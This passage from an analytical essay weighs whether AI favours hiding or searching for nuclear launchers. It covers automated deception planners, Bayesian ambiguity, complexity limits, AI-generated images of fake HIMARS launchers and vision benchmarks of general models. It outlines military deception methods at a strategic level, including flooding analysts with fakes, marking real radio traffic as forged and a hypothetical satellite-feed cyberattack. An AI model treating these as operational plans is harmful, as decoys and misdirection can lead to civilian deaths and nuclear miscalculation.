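Edward Geist, a researcher at the think tank RAND, makes the main argument that better AI helps the side that hides. In *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), he argues that AI could greatly affect deterrence even if it never makes retaliatory forces easy to find. Geist and Blumenthal (2019) had already described "fog of war machines" in *Military Deception*, automated planners that would use decoys, false radio traffic and the placement of real equipment to confuse an enemy's sensors and analysts.

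Geist and Blumenthal think deception has been less common than its advantages would suggest because people planned it haphazardly. It also uses resources and can backfire if the enemy sees through it. British planners in the Second World War improvised but still persuaded Germany to expect the Allied landing at the Pas-de-Calais instead of Normandy. An automated planner could, in principle, try thousands of schemes against a simulated enemy before anyone built a decoy.

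The Normandy deception pushed the enemy towards one false belief. The scholars Daniel and Herbig, cited in War on the Rocks, call this kind of deception misleading and say it leaves the victim "very certain and very wrong". Their other kind increases ambiguity by giving the enemy several plausible possibilities. According to a US Army manual cited in the Federation of American Scientists' *Military Deception*, ambiguity should delay an enemy's decisions or even paralyse them. Geist and Blumenthal expect AI to be especially good at producing ambiguity.

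Suppose a launcher is in one of 20 shelters. Its owner could plant evidence that it is in shelter 7, and a searcher who believed this would strike the wrong place. But if the searcher discovered that the evidence was planted, shelter 7 would become the least likely place, and the deception would have helped the search.

Now suppose the owner gives all 20 shelters the same tracks, heat and radio traffic. The searcher may know that 19 of them are empty, but each still has a 5% chance of holding the launcher. By Bayes' rule, evidence changes the odds between two possibilities only if it is more likely under one than under the other, and these signs are equally likely whichever shelter holds the launcher. Ambiguity can therefore work on an observer who knows about the deception. To have a 95% chance of destroying the launcher, the searcher would have to strike 19 shelters.

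Karadeniz (2025), in an Insight Turkey review also titled *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, reports that Geist's book uses the term "engineered multistability" for deliberately creating such situations. The term comes from cognitive science and describes something people can reasonably interpret in more than one way, like the drawing that can look like a duck or a rabbit.

The owner can also make real things look fake. A program that detects fakes has to learn from examples known to be genuine. Geist and Blumenthal suggest that an army could add signs of forgery to its real radio traffic, so that the enemy could no longer tell which examples were genuine. The searcher's labels would then be unreliable before any model had learned from them.

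Geist and Blumenthal favour the hider mainly because it has complete data on its own forces, while the searcher has to learn from data that are noisy, incomplete and possibly false. This is a real advantage, but the searcher also has one, because it knows its own sensors and detector. A hider that tests a cover against its own satellites doesn't learn how the cover would look to the enemy's. Geist and Blumenthal themselves quote the strategist Paul Bracken's remark that it is hard to prove a deception will work. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes the missiles and the hunt for them as two systems that evolve in response to each other, which seems more accurate than giving either side a permanent advantage.

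### Whether more data would help

In *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of Geist's book, Lin (2025) largely agrees with Geist and gives two arguments for the claim in the review's title. The first is that some of the data may be false. A searcher needs a theory of which sources to trust in order to decide which reports to ignore, and more reports can't supply that theory because they may be false too.

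The second argument comes from computational complexity, the study of how fast the work of solving a problem grows with its size. If each of 30 reports could be either true or false, there are 2³⁰, or about a billion, combinations. With 40 reports there are about a trillion. A good program can skip combinations that are self-contradictory, but in the worst case the work still grows faster than anyone can add computers. If a program had to check every combination, a computer twice as fast could handle only one more report in the same time.

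Lin gives two reasons why the search may not be hopeless. The complexity result covers the worst case, and a commander might face only easier cases. An approximate answer may also take far less computation than the best one.

Both are weaker against an adversary. Ordinary clutter is unlikely to produce the hardest possible case, but a hider has an incentive to look for it, just as the "max" in the worst-case error selects the most harmful change to a picture. An approximate method might guarantee finding at least half as many targets as the best possible search. That might be very useful to an army hunting tanks, but in an attack on 10 nuclear launchers it could miss five.

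Lin's most persuasive point, which doesn't depend on complexity, is that it is "absurd" to suppose nuclear states would do nothing as their forces became easier to find. When radar exposed bombers, air forces turned to jamming, low flight and chaff (clouds of metal strips that produce false echoes). Missile builders responded to missile defences with multiple warheads and decoys.

Ludvik expects great powers to keep their arsenals safe if they pay for it, but doubts that smaller regional powers can keep up. Karadeniz criticizes Geist's book for saying little about regions such as South Asia and the Middle East. This omission is important because it leaves out several of the smaller arsenals for which Lieber and Press's argument is strongest. Karadeniz also finds no specific proposals in the book for managing crises or controlling arms.

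### Launchers that exist only in pictures

Image generators make it much cheaper to fake the presence of military equipment. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (Meier, 2025), a study for the Swiss defence procurement agency armasuisse, considers how an army could fake HIMARS rocket launchers without building wooden ones. The army could generate pictures of launchers at chosen places to mislead an enemy about where they were and how many existed.

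Early image generators often gave military vehicles the wrong number of axles. Meier reports that making the generator follow given outlines reduces such errors. Researchers have used the same method to produce satellite pictures of Scotland from ordinary map data, and a newer system can generate them for anywhere on Earth. People are poor at spotting generated pictures. In two studies that Meier cites, participants misclassified 38.7% of the pictures in one and about 50% in the other.

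An army could also create ambiguity by posting large numbers of false pictures on the social media channels that enemy analysts watch, or by hiding one genuine leaked picture of an air defence system among hundreds of false ones. An analyst who can check 200 pictures a day can check all of them if only 20 arrive and all are genuine. If the army adds 1,980 false ones and the analyst picks at random, only about two of the pictures checked that day will be genuine.

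The limits are partly technical. Meier found that convincing photographs of anything beyond simple portraits were still hard to produce in early 2025, and that a person usually had to check the quality. Generators have improved since, so this limit may not last.

A more lasting limit on synthetic imagery is that the hiding side has to get it to the searcher. A false picture on social media doesn't change the pictures from an enemy's own drone. To change those, an army needs a physical decoy or has to break into the system that carries them. Meier describes a hypothetical cyberattack that inserts false pictures into an enemy's supply of commercial satellite images, but gives no real case. Synthetic imagery is therefore a greater threat to searchers who depend on public or purchased pictures than to those with their own satellites. It also helps searchers, who can train detectors on it, as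 the TNO researchers did.

False launchers can also endanger people. If an enemy fires at a generated launcher that seems to stand beside a real farmhouse, the missile could kill the people who live there. Opinio Juris' *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War* (2026) discusses who is legally responsible when a fog-of-war machine causes an enemy to harm civilians.

Retraining could help the searcher catch up with new deceptions, but only if the searcher learns which of its reports were wrong. Ukraine gets such evidence from daily strike videos. Nobody strikes nuclear launchers in peacetime, so a country could search for them for decades without finding out how many it had missed. It can watch exercises, but the launchers' owner decides what to show. The hider has a similar problem, since an enemy that has seen through a disguise will keep quiet about it. Decoys add to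 the searcher's difficulty because they are cheap enough for the hider to use even if each one works only until the next update.

### Do stronger general models change the balance?

General AI models have become extremely good at mathematics and programming. If they became equally good at interpreting pictures, searchers could expect to benefit from every new version. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models.

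Kelly and colleagues also tested whether models did better with longer reasoning. Their strictest score counts a group of four related questions as passed only if the model answers each one correctly four times in a row. Switching Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low reasoning effort cut this score from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision tasks. Longer reasoning apparently does little to help a model that has misread a picture.

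Perception is a weak point in other tests too. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) attributes 53% of 8,573 failures by 24 models to perception. Different models also tend to fail on the same items. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), all eight models tested before GPT-6 Astra was added failed the same 461 of 2,876 items in all three runs. This may help a hider who doesn't know which model the enemy uses, because a picture that defeats one model may well defeat others.

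Apart from the gains from longer reasoning, perception is also improving quickly from one model version to the next. On the strict vision score, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 73.9% and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 90.2%. Anthropic's Claude Fable rose from 30.5% to 62.4% between versions 5.1 and 5.2.

The test had no adversary, so it can't show which side benefits. Kelly and colleagues did select questions that at least one of several older models had answered wrongly, which is a little like searching for weaknesses. Most of the models they then tested came out after the questions were finished, and the best of them answered nearly all correctly. This suggests that weaknesses found in one generation of models often disappear in the next. But a hider would search for new weaknesses in the new model, which they did not do. The camouflage that Fang and colleagues designed against another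 detector also fooled general models, but those were earlier ones, and nobody seems to have tried it on the latest.

The questions also had to be easy for people. In 16% of the failures that Kelly and colleagues examined, the model misjudged an object that was partly hidden or overlapped another. These cases are the closest the test comes to camouflage, but people could generally still work out the answer from the picture. A launcher in a closed shelter isn't visible to a camera, so even a model with perfect vision wouldn't find it.

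Stronger reasoning could still help find that launcher through other evidence. A model might connect a closed road, a fuel delivery and a change in radio traffic that no analyst had time to compare. The same ability would help the launcher's owner fake a road closure and a fuel delivery that fit together. Which side gains more probably depends on how many of these traces the owner can control. The owner can control the guards' radios more easily than the phones of people living along the road.

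### What governments believe about the search

Governments may act on their beliefs about the balance between hiding and searching before anyone can measure it. Horowitz argues that the more a nuclear state trusts its ability to retaliate, the less likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI. A state that fears losing its launchers might automate more of its warning and launch systems. He suggests that North Korea, or even Pakistan, might be more tempted to do so than a state with secure forces.

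Horowitz expects people to overrate a new technology at first and then, after failures, to trust it too little. While AI is overrated, a government could believe that its AI had found every enemy launcher when it had found only the decoys. Its opponent could wrongly fear that its well-hidden weapons had been found, and strike first to avoid losing them. Horowitz says there is not yet enough evidence to judge how AI affects nuclear stability, and Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, doubts that the question has a single answer.

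Geist and Blumenthal don't expect better deception to make governments feel safe. A state with well-hidden launchers still can't see what its opponent is hiding, and even a sincere offer of inspections could look like a staged display. They expect more vigilance, more spending and a "more jittery world".
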